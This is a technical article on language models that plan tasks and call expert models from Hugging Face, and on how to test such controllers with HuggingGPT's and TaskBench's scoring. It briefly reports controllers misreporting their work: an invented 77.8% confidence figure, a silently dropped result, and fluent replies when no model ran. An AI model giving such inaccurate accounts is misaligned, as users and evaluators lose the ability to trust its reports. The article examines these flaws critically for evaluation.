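# Language models as controllers of models on public hubs, and how to evaluate them

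## What a controller over hub models is

A controller is a language model that answers a request by using other AI models. It splits the request into tasks, picks a model for each task from a public catalogue, collects the results and writes a reply from them. The catalogue is a model hub, a website where anyone can publish trained models for others to download or call; the best known is Hugging Face. The models that do the tasks, such as recognising speech or generating a picture, are called expert models. "Expert" here means only that a model does one kind of task, not that it does it well.

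*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) described the system that later ones followed, with ChatGPT as the controller. In one example, a user gave the system an image file to read. ChatGPT wrote a plan, which is a list of tasks with their inputs and dependencies. The plan was to extract the text from the image and then turn that text into speech. A Microsoft model for printed text extracted an invoice number, and a Facebook speech model turned it into a sound file. ChatGPT, which had not processed the image or generated the audio itself, then told the user what the image contained, where to find the recording and which models had done the work.

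### What the hub holds

A model on the hub is a folder of files, usually with a model card, a description page written by its publisher. In *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks publishers to cover a model's intended uses, limitations, training data and evaluation results, but its *LLM Course documentation* describes the card and each part of it as optional. A thin card matters more to a controller than to a person browsing the hub, because the card and a few statistics may be all the information the controller has about the model. The descriptions that HuggingGPT worked from were uneven. The one for Google's FLAN-T5 opens more like advertising than documentation, with the sentence "If you already know T5, FLAN-T5 is just better at everything".

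Each model can also have a task type, the hub's label for what the model does, such as object detection or translation. Hugging Face's *Tasks* defines these types by the "shape" of a model's inputs and outputs and describes them as fairly coarse. For example, the sample candidate for classifying tables in HuggingGPT's task list is a model that detects leukaemia cells, and a model that spots card fraud could have the same label. Some models, such as RETFound, a model for retinal scans, have no task type in Hugging Face's public listing, so a controller that searches by task type would miss them.

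Somebody has to run a model's files before a controller can use the model. An endpoint is the address at which a running model accepts inputs and returns outputs, and most hub models have no public one. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers*, the documentation for a service through which partner companies run hub models for a fee, gives the number of models available as "hundreds" in one place and "thousands" in another. Either figure is a tiny share of the hub's some three million models. Anyone who wants to use one of the others has to download it and supply the hardware. Shen and colleagues used both methods, running common or slow models on their own machines and calling cloud endpoints for the rest. A program can also use some models through Spaces, which are applications hosted on Hugging Face. A Space is often a model with an interface that a program can call.

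### Why the design arose in 2023

In the spring of 2023, the language models available to most people could only read and write text. Separate models captioned pictures, transcribed speech and generated video, and thousands of them were free to download. Shen and colleagues saw that any model's function can be described in words, so ChatGPT could read the descriptions and decide which model to call.

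Besides the text-only limit, Shen and colleagues made two arguments that don't depend on whether the controller can see or hear. Many requests need several models in sequence, with the output of one as the input of the next, and a language model alone had no way to arrange that. They also pointed out that on some hard tasks a general language model still did worse than a model fine-tuned for the job, that is, trained further on examples of it.

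Other groups were working on the same gap. Some trained single models on pictures and text together; Flamingo, BLIP-2 and Kosmos-1 are the examples that Shen and colleagues cite. Others, like them, left the language model as it was and gave it tools:

- Visual ChatGPT joined ChatGPT to a set of image models, among them BLIP for describing pictures and ControlNet for steering the generation of new ones.
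- VisProg, which appeared in late 2022, had a language model turn a request about an image into a short program whose steps call vision tools.
- ViperGPT had a language model write ordinary Python code to answer a question about an image, and then ran the code.

In all three, the developers chose in advance which tools the language model could use, and the tools were mainly for visual work. HuggingGPT's controller instead chose from an open set of models published by strangers, based on the models' descriptions. Adding a model required only adding its description. The system covered 24 task types across language, images, sound and video.

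In practice, ChatGPT could choose from only part of the catalogue. The developers fixed the 24 task types in advance. Because a prompt has limited room, ChatGPT saw only a short candidate list for each task, made up of the most downloaded models of the right type. It could not choose a better model on the hub if too few people had downloaded it.

### What has changed since

The most obvious reason for the design was that language models could not take in images or sound, and that reason has mostly gone. Leading language models now take in images, and several take in sound. The hub's 52 task filters include "Image-Text-to-Text", for models that accept a picture along with a written question, and "Any-to-Any", for models that handle several media in both directions. An assistant of late 2026 could read that invoice number without an expert model. Only tests of the finished result can show whether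 a controller with experts still does better than one such model on the same request.

Controllers have become much easier to use since HuggingGPT, which was research code. Hugging Face now runs a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for assistants to discover and call outside tools. Through this server, ChatGPT, Claude Desktop and several code editors can search the hub and run Spaces. Users can pick the Spaces beforehand or turn on an option that lets the assistant find and call suitable ones during a conversation. With that option on, an ordinary assistant does much of what HuggingGPT did, and it may call software its user has never heard of.

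*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counted 1.88 million models on the hub in data that run to August 2025, and by September 2026 there were more than 3 million. In the 2025 data, 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Someone who tests a controller therefore faces a small set of heavily used models and a vast number of others, with little evidence about them beyond what their publishers wrote.

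The hub may also change hands. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). He promised that it would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. In October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters story summarised in Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. As of 4 December, the sale had not closed and still needed regulators' clearance (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

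Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the hub and, by Huang's account, contributes more open models and data to it than anyone else. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will also own the search, download counts and hosting service that controllers use to find and reach everyone's models. Nothing so far indicates that Nvidia would use these to favour its own models. An evaluator can still record which publishers' models a controller picks before and after the sale, to see whether the proportions change.

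### Where specialised models are still needed

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder, has long argued that models built for a particular use, field, language or type of hardware often work better than one model for everything. The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast* reported this argument when the hub passed one million models. In its spring report on open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) added that organisations relying only on closed systems often pay more and have less freedom to adapt them. Both claims come from a company whose business depends on hosting a variety of models. The needs they describe are real enough, though the evidence for each varies.

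Medicine is an obvious candidate for specialised models. The hub has models for retinal scans and for leukaemia cells, and few general assistants have had much training on either. But a specialised model may not beat a large general one at its own task, and a hospital would want to compare them before relying on the specialised one. For regional languages, the need for specialised models is clear, but few exist. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that, of the models whose publishers state any language, over 75% list English. A controller looking for a speech recogniser in a smaller language may find only a handful, or none.

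Media generation remains a strong case for using a controller, because a model that takes in a medium may be unable to produce it. An "Image-Text-to-Text" model, for example, can describe a photograph but returns only text. Many assistants still have to call another model or tool to produce a video clip, a narrated recording or a picture in a set style.

Small models on the hub can also save money. The background remover RMBG-1.4 has 44 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), whereas large language models have many billions, so processing ten thousand product photographs with it costs very little. People do seem to favour small models. *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's mid-year figures, reports that models with under a billion parameters received 83% of all-time downloads. Downloads are only a rough sign of use, and that total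 includes many text tools that no controller would call to process a picture or a recording.

Privacy and control are a further reason to run models locally, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists both among the things that draw organisations to open models. Running only the expert models locally gives only part of this benefit. HuggingGPT could do so, but it sent the user's request and the experts' results to a controller on OpenAI's servers. A clinic with the same arrangement would keep its scans on site but send out the findings, unless it ran the controller locally too.

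### Controlling and routing

Routing is a simpler design that is easy to confuse with a controller, partly because Shen and colleagues write about routing requests to expert models. A router picks one of several language models to answer a whole question and returns that model's answer. It is usually meant to save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Unlike a controller, a router doesn't make a plan or pass one model's output to another.

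Because of this difference, routers and controllers need different tests. An evaluator can put every test question to every model in a router's pool, grade all the answers, and check how often the router picked the best model or the cheapest adequate one. There is no such table of grades for a controller, because its models do different jobs, the best choice for one task can depend on what an earlier task returned, and there may be several good plans for the same request. If a controller's plan has only one task and that task is text generation, choosing the expert model amounts to routing.

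Hugging Face uses the word in another sense. The caller names a model, and Hugging Face's Inference Providers service routes the call to one of the companies that host it, by default the fastest, or the cheapest if the caller asks.

### What there is to test

An evaluator examines the plan, the choice of model, the run and the answer. In the invoice example, a plan without the speech task would have produced no recording, however well the first model read the text. Even with a correct plan, the controller could have chosen the wrong model, since "image-to-text" covers models that caption photographs as well as models that read print. If it chose the right model, the run could still have failed because the endpoint was down or too slow.

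The answer needs its own check even when every earlier step has worked, as another of Shen and colleagues' demonstrations shows. A user asked what the animal in a picture was and what it was doing. One expert model returned "tiger", with a score of 0.89. A second ranked "sitting" (0.83) above "laying down" (0.74). A third captioned the picture as a striped zebra on a rock. ChatGPT replied that the animal was a tiger and that it was laying down, with 77.8% confidence. It was right to ignore the zebra, but it passed over the second model's first choice without saying so, and the 77.8% figure appears nowhere in the expert models' results.

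## Running a request from plan to answer

HuggingGPT handles a request in four stages: planning, choosing the models, running them and writing the reply. Shen and colleagues described these stages in their paper and released the program. A copy of the code on Hugging Face differs from the paper in several places, which matters to testers because the code produces the results.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph, photo.jpg, and writes, "detect the pose in this picture, then draw a girl reading a book in that pose". The request needs two models. One finds the person's head, arms and legs and returns them as a stick figure. The other draws a picture from a line of text and a stick figure.

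### Writing the plan

ChatGPT writes the plan in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that a program can read. Each task has four fields. The "task" field gives the task type, which has to come from a fixed list, and "id" gives the task a number. The "dep" field lists the tasks that must finish first, with -1 for none, and "args" holds the inputs. For the pose request, the plan looks like this:

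| task | id | dep | args |
|---|---|---|---|
| pose-detection | 0 | -1 | image: photo.jpg |
| pose-text-to-image | 1 | 0 | text: "a girl reading a book"; image: `<resource>-0` |

The last entry is a placeholder for whatever task 0 produces. The stick figure doesn't exist yet when ChatGPT writes the plan, so ChatGPT can't give its file name. The program swaps in the real file later.

The planning prompt contains the format, the list of task types, the conversation so far and a few demonstrations that each pair a request with its correct plan. One demonstration in the paper has almost the same plan as the pose request, but pairs it with a request for an "HED image", a kind of outline drawing. The released settings, also on Hugging Face, have a separate task type for HED images. Shen and colleagues found little further improvement beyond four demonstrations, so a prompt may have only a few,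 and one mismatched pair could mislead the controller.

The program includes the conversation in ChatGPT's prompt because users refer back to earlier files. When the conversation gets too long, the program drops the oldest messages, two at a time, until 800 tokens (pieces of words) are free for the plan. A file that the user mentioned only at the start can therefore disappear from the prompt.

References can also go wrong in a short conversation. In one of Shen and colleagues' demonstrations, a user asked for an outline drawing of a photograph and then for a new picture based on "the above canny image", meaning the outline. The printed plan instead passes the original photograph to the drawing model. The reply doesn't mention this, and the paper presents the conversation as a successful example of tracking context.

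The program then edits the plan. It discards ChatGPT's "dep" fields and works out the dependencies again from the placeholders. This makes no difference to the plan above. But suppose ChatGPT had correctly listed task 0 as a dependency and then written photo.jpg where the placeholder should be. The program would start both tasks at once, and the drawing model would receive the photograph. A test that looked only at "dep" would mark that plan as correct.

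If ChatGPT's output isn't valid JSON, the program abandons the plan and has ChatGPT reply as an ordinary chatbot. The user may then get a fluent answer even though no expert model has run.

### Choosing the models

Shen and colleagues treat the choice of model as a multiple-choice question with one right answer. The options are the K most downloaded models for the task type. ChatGPT receives the request, the task and the candidates' descriptions, and returns the name of one model with a reason. Ranking by downloads assumes that they reflect popularity and quality "to some extent".

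The released settings set K to 5 and cut each description to 100 characters. For captioning, one candidate is nlpconnect/vit-gpt2-image-captioning, whose description begins "This is an image captioning model trained by @ydshieh in flax". This gives ChatGPT the name of the model's trainer and the software used, but no information about the training images or how well the model works. ChatGPT also receives the model's likes, languages and tags, and whether its endpoint is local or remote. The prompt includes a preference for local endpoints.

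During a request, the code on Hugging Face reads a stored file of models instead of searching the hub. It takes the first 20 models of the right type and checks which have a running endpoint, stopping once it finds five. A well-known model can be left out because its status check came back late, and ChatGPT can receive different candidates on two runs of the same request. If only one model is available, the program uses it without asking ChatGPT to choose.

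ChatGPT can choose a hub model for 18 of the 35 task types listed in the settings. Another 12 have fixed models, and the remaining 5, which are text tasks such as summarisation and translation, go to ChatGPT itself. Both tasks in the pose request have fixed models, including lllyasviel/sd-controlnet-openpose for the drawing. The program logs the reason for that model as "ControlNet is the best model for this task", although neither ChatGPT nor the program has compared it with any other. A tester who uses the logged reasons as evidence of ChatGPT's judgement has to remove the automatic ones first.

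### Running the tasks

For the pose request, the program starts task 0 immediately and checks for a result about twice a second. When the result arrives, the program replaces the placeholder with the path of the stick figure and starts task 1. Tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time. In a longer version of this request, Shen and colleagues also asked for a spoken description of the picture, and ChatGPT planned six tasks. Three of these (captioning, classifying the image and detecting objects) don't need each other's results.

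Local endpoints are faster than remote ones but cover fewer models, so the system uses a local endpoint if one exists and otherwise calls a remote one. Shen and colleagues give three reasons for running a model locally: it has no remote endpoint, it is slow, or network access is limited. The pose request needs local endpoints because the released program can run its pose and drawing models only locally. If the program is set to use only remote endpoints, both tasks return errors.

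Other failures are harder to notice. If the pose model crashes, the program records an error as the result of task 0 and, because a result now exists, starts task 1. The program finds no stick figure to replace the placeholder, so it falls back on task 0's input, the original photograph. The drawing model may then produce a plausible picture of a girl reading in the wrong pose. This fallback is useful in other plans. For example, an object detector returns a list of objects with their positions, and the next task may well need the original picture.

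If the program waits about 40 seconds without starting a new task, it stops launching tasks, lets the running ones finish, and goes on to the reply. For example, if the pose model takes a minute, the drawing task never starts.

### Writing the answer

In the last stage, ChatGPT receives the request and a log of the tasks, the chosen models and their results. Under the released prompt, ChatGPT must answer the request first, then describe how it produced the answer and give the path of every file. The prompt also includes a warning that some results may be wrong, and ChatGPT must admit failure if there are no results. For the pose request, ChatGPT would name the two models and give the path of the new picture.

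ChatGPT would do this without having seen the picture. The log contains only a file path, so ChatGPT can't check whether the girl has a book or is in the right pose. When an expert model returns text, such as a caption or a list of objects, ChatGPT can at least compare it with the other results.

The paper's examples give limited evidence of how well it does so. In one, the user asked for a detailed description of a photograph of dogs on grass, but the printed object-detection result lists a bus, an aeroplane and a person. The positions and scores match those in another example, which uses a picture of an airport, so this is probably a mistake in preparing the paper. ChatGPT's reply mentions only the dogs and their surroundings, but readers can't tell from the printed log whether ChatGPT ignored a bad result or never received one.

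The program writes every run that ends in a composed reply to a file of successes, even if some of the tasks failed or never started, so counting the entries in that file doesn't give a success rate.

### Counting the calls

HuggingGPT calls the controller up to n + 2 times for a plan with n tasks, once to make the plan, once for each choice of model, and once to write the reply. The pose request therefore needs four calls in the paper's design but two in the released program, which assigns both models itself. The six-task version needs eight calls in the paper's design and at most six in the program.

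The calls for the plan and the reply can't overlap with anything else. In between, the program chooses each model just before running it. If a choice takes s seconds and a model takes r seconds to run, n tasks in a chain add about n(s + r) seconds, while n independent tasks add about s + r. A program could reduce the delay in a chain by making all the choices at once, straight after planning, because the best drawing model usually doesn't depend on what the stick figure looks like.

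The computation a request takes depends on the length of the prompts as well as the number of calls. Five descriptions of 100 characters each add little to a prompt. Unnecessary tasks add more, since each can require another model choice, another model run and a longer log for the reply. The released prompt therefore includes an instruction for ChatGPT to plan as few tasks as possible, but one demonstration in the paper uses four tasks to answer what an animal is and what it is doing.

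### The whole plan at once, or one step at a time

Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT write the entire plan in one call. They contrast this with AutoGPT, AgentGPT and BabyAGI, agent programs from the same spring, in which a language model chose each task after seeing the result of the last one. If the photograph had no person in it, HuggingGPT would still go on to the drawing, while a step-by-step controller could stop and ask for another photograph.

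A person or a program can inspect a complete plan before anything runs. HuggingGPT's code has an option to return the plan and stop there, which is convenient for testing. Shen and colleagues argue that planning step by step takes many more calls and that one wrong step can send the system into an endless loop. They didn't measure either problem, and they accept that a single plan may contain mistakes that nothing later corrects. They conclude that each method could borrow from the other.

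Step-by-step control also gets more expensive with each step, because the controller rereads the record of earlier steps. If the starting prompt has p tokens and each step adds h more, the controller reads np + hn(n − 1)/2 tokens over n steps. The second term is h for the two-step pose request and 190h for a request with 20 steps. Some providers reduce this expense by charging less for text they have already processed.

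A reasonable compromise is to write the whole plan first and go back to the controller only when a task fails or produces no result. When nothing goes wrong, this takes no more calls to the controller than HuggingGPT's method. However, it needs a program that can detect failure, and HuggingGPT's program treats an error message like any other result.

### Structured plans or program code

A controller can also write a short program instead of a list of tasks. With invented function names, the pose request might become:

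```python
pose = detect_pose("photo.jpg")
picture = draw_from_pose("a girl reading a book", pose)
```

The variable "pose" serves the same purpose as the placeholder. Code can also include conditions and loops, which HuggingGPT's plan format lacks. For example, one more line could stop the run if the first model found nobody in the photograph, and a loop could repeat the two steps for every photograph in a folder.

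Hugging Face adopted this approach soon after HuggingGPT appeared. *Hugging Face Transformers Agent* (Willison, 2023) describes a new feature that used a language model to turn a written request into calls to Hugging Face models. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists options to return the code without running it and to use remote endpoints instead of local tools. According to Hugging Face's *Agents & Tools*, a later version offered one agent that wrote all its code in a single attempt and another that worked step by step. A developer who prefers code therefore still has to decide how far ahead the controller should plan.

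Hugging Face has since moved this work to a separate library, smolagents, and Hugging Face's *Tools* records that agents were removed from the older library. When smolagents came out, The Decoder reported that writing actions as code cut the number of steps by 30% and reduced calls to the language model. These reductions are plausible because a single piece of code can call several tools, so both lines of the pose program could run as one step.

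Some evidence suggests that systems that write code do better overall, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the code. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared several systems on a test they had built for their own controller, ControlLLM. Two systems that write programs, ViperGPT (which writes Python) and VisProg, scored 8.19 and 6.27, while HuggingGPT scored 5.24. The two program-writing systems differ by almost 2 points, so something besides the format must matter a good deal.

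Code is also harder to check than a structured plan and more dangerous to run. A program can quickly confirm that a HuggingGPT plan uses only listed task types and that every placeholder points to an earlier task. Generated code can do anything its environment allows, including deleting files. *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026) lists several sandboxes, closed environments that limit what the code can reach. A structured plan is probably enough for a service that handles a few predictable kinds of request, but code is more attractive when requests involve repetition or decisions along the way.

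### A fixed catalogue or discovery at run time

HuggingGPT's controller was meant to draw on an open and growing hub, but the released program works from its stored list. When a copy of Shen and colleagues' demonstration page was saved in December 2025, the folder with that list had not changed since the first upload, and the demonstration showed only "Runtime error".

Hugging Face's MCP server, by contrast, gives an assistant access to the current hub. Its Dynamic Spaces option lets the assistant find Spaces for itself. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* still labeled this option experimental in April 2026, but Hugging Face had dropped the label by July.

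With Dynamic Spaces on, an assistant could handle the pose request by first searching for Spaces that detect poses, using a search that matches the meaning of a query and not just its words. It would then call one with the photograph, receive the stick figure, and look for a second Space that can draw from it. The assistant can call a Space this way only if the Space's developer has made it available through MCP, according to Glama's listing of the server's tools. MintMCP's listing also includes a "discover" function, which shows the assistant what kinds of task are available.

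This differs from HuggingGPT in two useful ways. The candidates come from a search based on the request, so an obscure Space with a good description can be chosen. An assistant that accepts images can also look at the stick figure and the finished drawing before it replies, but only if the user's software passes images on to it. The Hugging Face server has a setting that removes them.

An assistant chooses among Spaces mostly by their descriptions, as ChatGPT did with models. A developer makes a Space callable by adding one setting to its code, and the server builds the tool's description from the functions' input types and written comments. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests using AI tools to write these comments. One of several risks of run-time discovery is therefore that an assistant may choose software based on a description that a language model wrote and nobody checked.

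Discovery also takes time. *Gradio Endpoint Discovery Optimization*, an engineering note by evalstate, reports that the server once took 60 to 120 seconds or more to look up ten Spaces, and repeated the lookup every time an assistant requested its list of tools. One dead Space could delay all the others. The server now stores this information between requests. Running the models still uses computing time, which Hugging Face (2025) counts against the quota of the user who made the request.

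Raw traffic is a poor measure of how much work such a server does. Hugging Face (2025) counted about 100 control messages, such as those that open a connection or list the tools, for each actual tool call. Smith (2026), in *Connecting ML With Agents and Skills*, gives a similar figure of 1% and warns that a high rate of tool calls may signal failure, because an assistant that can't get what it needs keeps calling tools. Calls per completed request are a better measure of the work a request takes.

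A fixed catalogue is easier to test and approve, and it suits an organisation that needs the same few tasks every day. Run-time discovery suits unusual requests for which nobody has prepared a tool. Docker's *Dynamic MCP* is one arrangement between the two. It lets an assistant search a catalogue and add tools by itself, but removes them when the session ends. It also lets the assistant use several tools in one piece of JavaScript, combining discovery with generated code.

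### The four limitations

Shen and colleagues named four limitations of their system: the quality of the plans, the time taken by repeated calls to the controller, the limited length of prompts, and instability, meaning that a language model may ignore its instructions or give wrong answers.

The limit on prompt length has eased the most. Shen and colleagues mention models that accepted 32,000 tokens, and some models now accept a million. At roughly 25 tokens per 100-character description, a million tokens would hold descriptions of about 40,000 models, but the hub has more than 3 million. Search matters more than prompt length here, because with it the assistant needs to read only the descriptions that match its query.

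Instability is less of a problem than it was. HuggingGPT's developers raised the probability of symbols such as braces to keep ChatGPT to the required format, and their program searched malformed answers for a model's name. Many current services can force a language model's output into a given format, which prevents most formatting errors. A correctly formatted plan can still name the wrong file, as in the outline-drawing example.

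It is less clear that the delay has shrunk. Controller calls are faster and cheaper than in 2023, and code agents may need fewer of them, but searching for tools adds steps that HuggingGPT didn't have. Generating a picture or video also takes time, no matter how fast the controller is.

Language models have become much better at planning since GPT-3.5, but there is still no guarantee in the design that a plan is feasible or optimal, as Shen and colleagues originally pointed out. A program can reject plans with unknown task types or missing inputs, but it is harder to check automatically whether a valid plan would satisfy the user.

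## Testing the plan

To test whether a controller's plans would satisfy users, evaluators usually collect requests for which people have already written what they consider a good plan, called the reference plan. The controller plans each request, and a program compares its plan with the reference. Because no expert model has to run, evaluators can test thousands of requests with little computation. However, a reference plan may be wrong, or may be only one of several good plans.

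### HuggingGPT's own test

Shen and colleagues collected 3,497 requests from annotators. Of these, 1,450 needed a single task and 1,917 needed a sequence of tasks. The other 130 were "graph" requests, whose plans branch or join, such as a request to say which of two pictures is more like a third. Writing that many plans by hand would have taken a lot of work, so GPT-4 wrote the reference plans. Expert annotators wrote the plans for a smaller set of 46 complex requests.

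The scores cover only the task types in a plan, not the inputs, so a plan that sends the wrong file to the right kind of model, as in the outline-drawing example, counts as correct. For a single task, the plan only has to name the same task type as the reference. For sequences, Shen and colleagues used F1 and edit distance. Edit distance is the number of tasks to add, remove or replace to turn the plan into the reference, scaled so that 0 means a perfect match. Graph requests can have several good plans, so for these they also used a yes-or-no verdict from GPT-4.

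Against GPT-4's labels, GPT-3.5 planned 52.62% of the single-task requests correctly, and Vicuna-7b, a small open model, managed 23.86%. Accuracy was much lower on the requests that people had labelled:

| Controller | Sequential requests | Graph requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7b | 0% | 4.17% |
| Vicuna-7b | 7.45% | 10.12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.18% | 20.83% |
| GPT-4 | 41.36% | 58.33% |

According to the paper's appendix, the human-labelled set has 24 sequential and 22 graph requests, but the percentages fit the reverse. On the graph requests, GPT-4's 58.33% is 14 out of 24 and GPT-3.5's 20.83% is 5 out of 24. No whole number out of 22 gives either figure. On the sequential requests, GPT-3.5's 18.18% is 4 out of 22. GPT-4's 41.36% fits neither total, since 9 out of 22 is 40.91% and 10 out of 24 is 41.67%. It may be a misprint or an average over several runs.

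With so few requests, the margin of error is large. For 14 correct plans out of 24, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.583 × 0.417 / 24) ≈ 0.20

or about 20 percentage points either way. GPT-4's true accuracy on graph requests of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, and on sequential requests from 21% to 62%. Its lead over GPT-3.5 on the graph requests, 37.5 points, is too big to put down to chance. The 23-point lead on the sequential requests is less certain, because the margin on that difference is about 26 points. A request-by-request comparison might narrow it, but the paper has only the totals. An evaluator who wants a margin of 5 points needs about 385 requests.

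### GPT-4 as author, judge and test subject

Every planning score in the HuggingGPT paper depends on GPT-4's labels or judgments, except the scores for those 46 requests and for a separate evaluation in which people judged 130 requests from plan to finished answer. GPT-3.5's 52.62% therefore measures its agreement with GPT-4. If GPT-4 tended to add an unnecessary captioning task, a controller that did the same would score higher than one that left it out.

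Shen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 while varying the demonstrations in the planning prompt. The experiment includes single-task requests, which only the GPT-4-labelled set contains, so they must have compared GPT-4's plans with its own labels. At best, the plans matched the labels on 67.52% of single-task requests, when the demonstrations covered ten task types. Even then, GPT-4's plan and label gave different task types for about a third of these requests, the simplest in the set. Some of the labels or plans may be wrong, and some requests may have more than one reasonable answer. In any of these cases, the labels are an unreliable standard for judging other models.

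GPT-4 judged the plans. It was given the request, the plan, and examples of good and bad plans, and it answered yes or no with a reason. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the inputs. Shen and colleagues mention a high correlation, without giving a figure, and warn that the verdicts aren't always correct. In describing the method, they define accuracy on graph requests as GPT-4's verdict. If that definition also applies to the human-labelled set, the 58.33% would be the share of its own plans that GPT-4 approved. That would also help explain why GPT-4 did better on graph requests than on sequences, even though sequences should be easier.

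Even an impartial model judge can miss errors in the connections between tasks. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that produces a poster and a chart, then sends each to the tool meant for the other. Each step looks reasonable on its own, so a judge that checks the steps one at a time may approve the plan.

The simplest precaution is to use different models, or people, for the labels and the verdicts. *Robobench* (2025), a test of planning for robots, uses reference plans annotated by people. It compares four judge models from three companies, with three versions of the prompt, on 200 items. Agreement was 0.948 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the scores don't depend much on one judge. The judges could still make the same mistakes, and a sample of human verdicts would help to find them.

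### Writing requests to fit the plans

Later in 2023, several of HuggingGPT's developers avoided part of this circularity in *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) by starting with the plans and having GPT-4 write requests to fit them.

TaskBench starts with a graph of the available tools. The part based on Hugging Face has 23 tools, each a task type such as translation or object detection. An arrow, or edge, runs from one task type to another if the second accepts the kind of output that the first produces. For example, speech recognition has an edge to translation, because it produces text and translation accepts text, but it has no edge to image classification. This graph has 225 edges. Two other parts cover multimedia tools and everyday services such as shopping.

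A program then picked small pieces of the graph at random, each with one to ten tasks. If it picked speech recognition, translation and text-to-speech, in that order, GPT-4 would receive this piece and write a matching request, such as "I have a French recording, example.wav, and I'd like to hear it in English". GPT-4 would also fill in the inputs and describe each step in words.

Because the program chose the tasks, the reference plan depends much less on how GPT-4 would plan. But GPT-4 still wrote the requests, and may have phrased them in ways that are easy for GPT-4 to interpret. Picking tasks at random can also produce requests that few people would make. Three experts gave a sample of 50 requests an average of 3.89 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 2.18 for requests that GPT-4 wrote after choosing the tools itself.

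GPT-4 wrote each item and, in the same response, checked it in the role of a strict teacher. A program also checked that each item's tasks and edges matched its piece of the graph. Of 12,217 Hugging Face items, 8,456 passed both checks, and 7,546 remained after human review.

Some errors remained after these checks. Shen and colleagues found errors in 18 of 148 randomly sampled TaskBench items, or about 12%. One request was to find articles about climate change, analyse their sentiment and translate any that weren't in English. In the reference plan, the translator receives the result of the sentiment analysis instead of the articles, so a controller that sensibly translated the articles first would lose points. Some requests were impossible to carry out or lacked necessary details, so even a perfect planner might not score 100%.

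### Scoring a plan against its reference

TaskBench has separate scores for the tasks, the edges and the inputs. Node F1 compares the task types in the plan with those in the reference. Edge F1 compares the connections, and an edge counts as correct only if both ends match. Both scores follow the same formula:

F1 = 2 × matches / (items in the plan + items in the reference)

If the controller leaves out the translation step for the French recording, the user will get the same French words back in a synthetic voice. The plan has two tasks, both among the three in the reference, so node F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. Its only edge, from speech recognition to text-to-speech, is not in the reference, so edge F1 is 0.

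The edit distance for this plan is one third, because adding one task would complete a list of three. The inputs get two F1 scores, one for their names and one for the names and values together. The plan gives an audio file to the speech recogniser and text to the speech generator, so the first score is 0.8. However, the text comes from the speech recogniser instead of the translator, so only one value is right and the second score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

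Suppose the hub has a model, listed under the task type "audio-to-audio", that translates speech directly into speech. A controller could then handle the request with a single task, which the reference doesn't contain.

| Score | Speech recognition, then text-to-speech | Audio-to-audio only |
|---|---|---|
| Node F1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Edge F1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit distance (0 is best) | 0.33 | 1 |
| F1 for input names | 0.8 | 0 |
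| F1 for input names and values | 0.4 | 0 |

The audio-to-audio plan could give the user exactly what they asked for, but it never scores better than the useless plan and usually scores worse.

TaskBench also measures how closely the controller's written description of the steps matches the reference wording. This is the least useful of its scores for someone running a controller, because the program that carries out the plan uses the tasks and inputs, not the wording of the description.

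Despite these problems, the scores seem reasonable for ranking models. On the Hugging Face part, TaskBench's ranking of the language models correlated with the ranking from human evaluation at 0.78 or 0.89, depending on the measure. That supports using TaskBench to choose between two controllers, but a node F1 of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of plans would work.

### TaskBench results from 2023 to 2026

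In the original tests, GPT-4 had the best scores on the Hugging Face part, with an F1 of 81.54 out of 100 for tasks (nodes) and 54.70 for the connections between them (edges). Claude 2 was close behind on nodes, at 79.00, but much further behind on edges, at 43.51. GPT-3.5 scored 69.49 and 33.36. All three models were better at naming the right tasks than at connecting them. GPT-4's F1 for inputs was also lower with the values included (60.86) than for the names alone (77.31).

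GPT-4's overall edge score is lower than its scores for chains (55.73) and for branching plans (56.39). This is probably because GPT-4 sometimes planned two or more tasks for a request that needed only one, and the extra edges counted as errors.

Longer plans were much harder to get completely right. Shen and colleagues broke down GPT-4's results by number of tools, apparently for the multimedia part, since the totals match. GPT-4 got 96% of one-tool plans exactly right, 60% of three-tool plans and 39% of six-tool plans. If each tool in a plan had an independent 96% chance of being right, about 89% of three-tool plans would be correct, so errors in choosing individual tools can't explain the whole drop. The controller also has to connect the tools correctly, and a longer request gives it more chances to choose a reasonable plan that differs from the reference.

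The newer results come from work on improving planners:

| Published | Controller | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Whole plan correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 81.54 | 54.70 | not given |
| March 2026 | GPT-4o | 79.60 | 55.27 | 34.20% |
| March 2026 | GPT-4o with a graph-based checker | 82.82 | 60.71 | 43.80% |
| August 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B, trained on this kind of plan | 98.71 | 87.90 | 77.44% |

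The two GPT-4o results come from Hao and colleagues, who used 500 of the Hugging Face requests. GPT-4o's F1 scores are close to GPT-4's, although the requests weren't the same. Only about a third of GPT-4o's plans matched the reference completely, despite a node F1 of almost 0.8. The French recording example shows that a plan can omit an essential task and still have a node F1 of 0.8, so evaluators should always report whole-plan accuracy as well.

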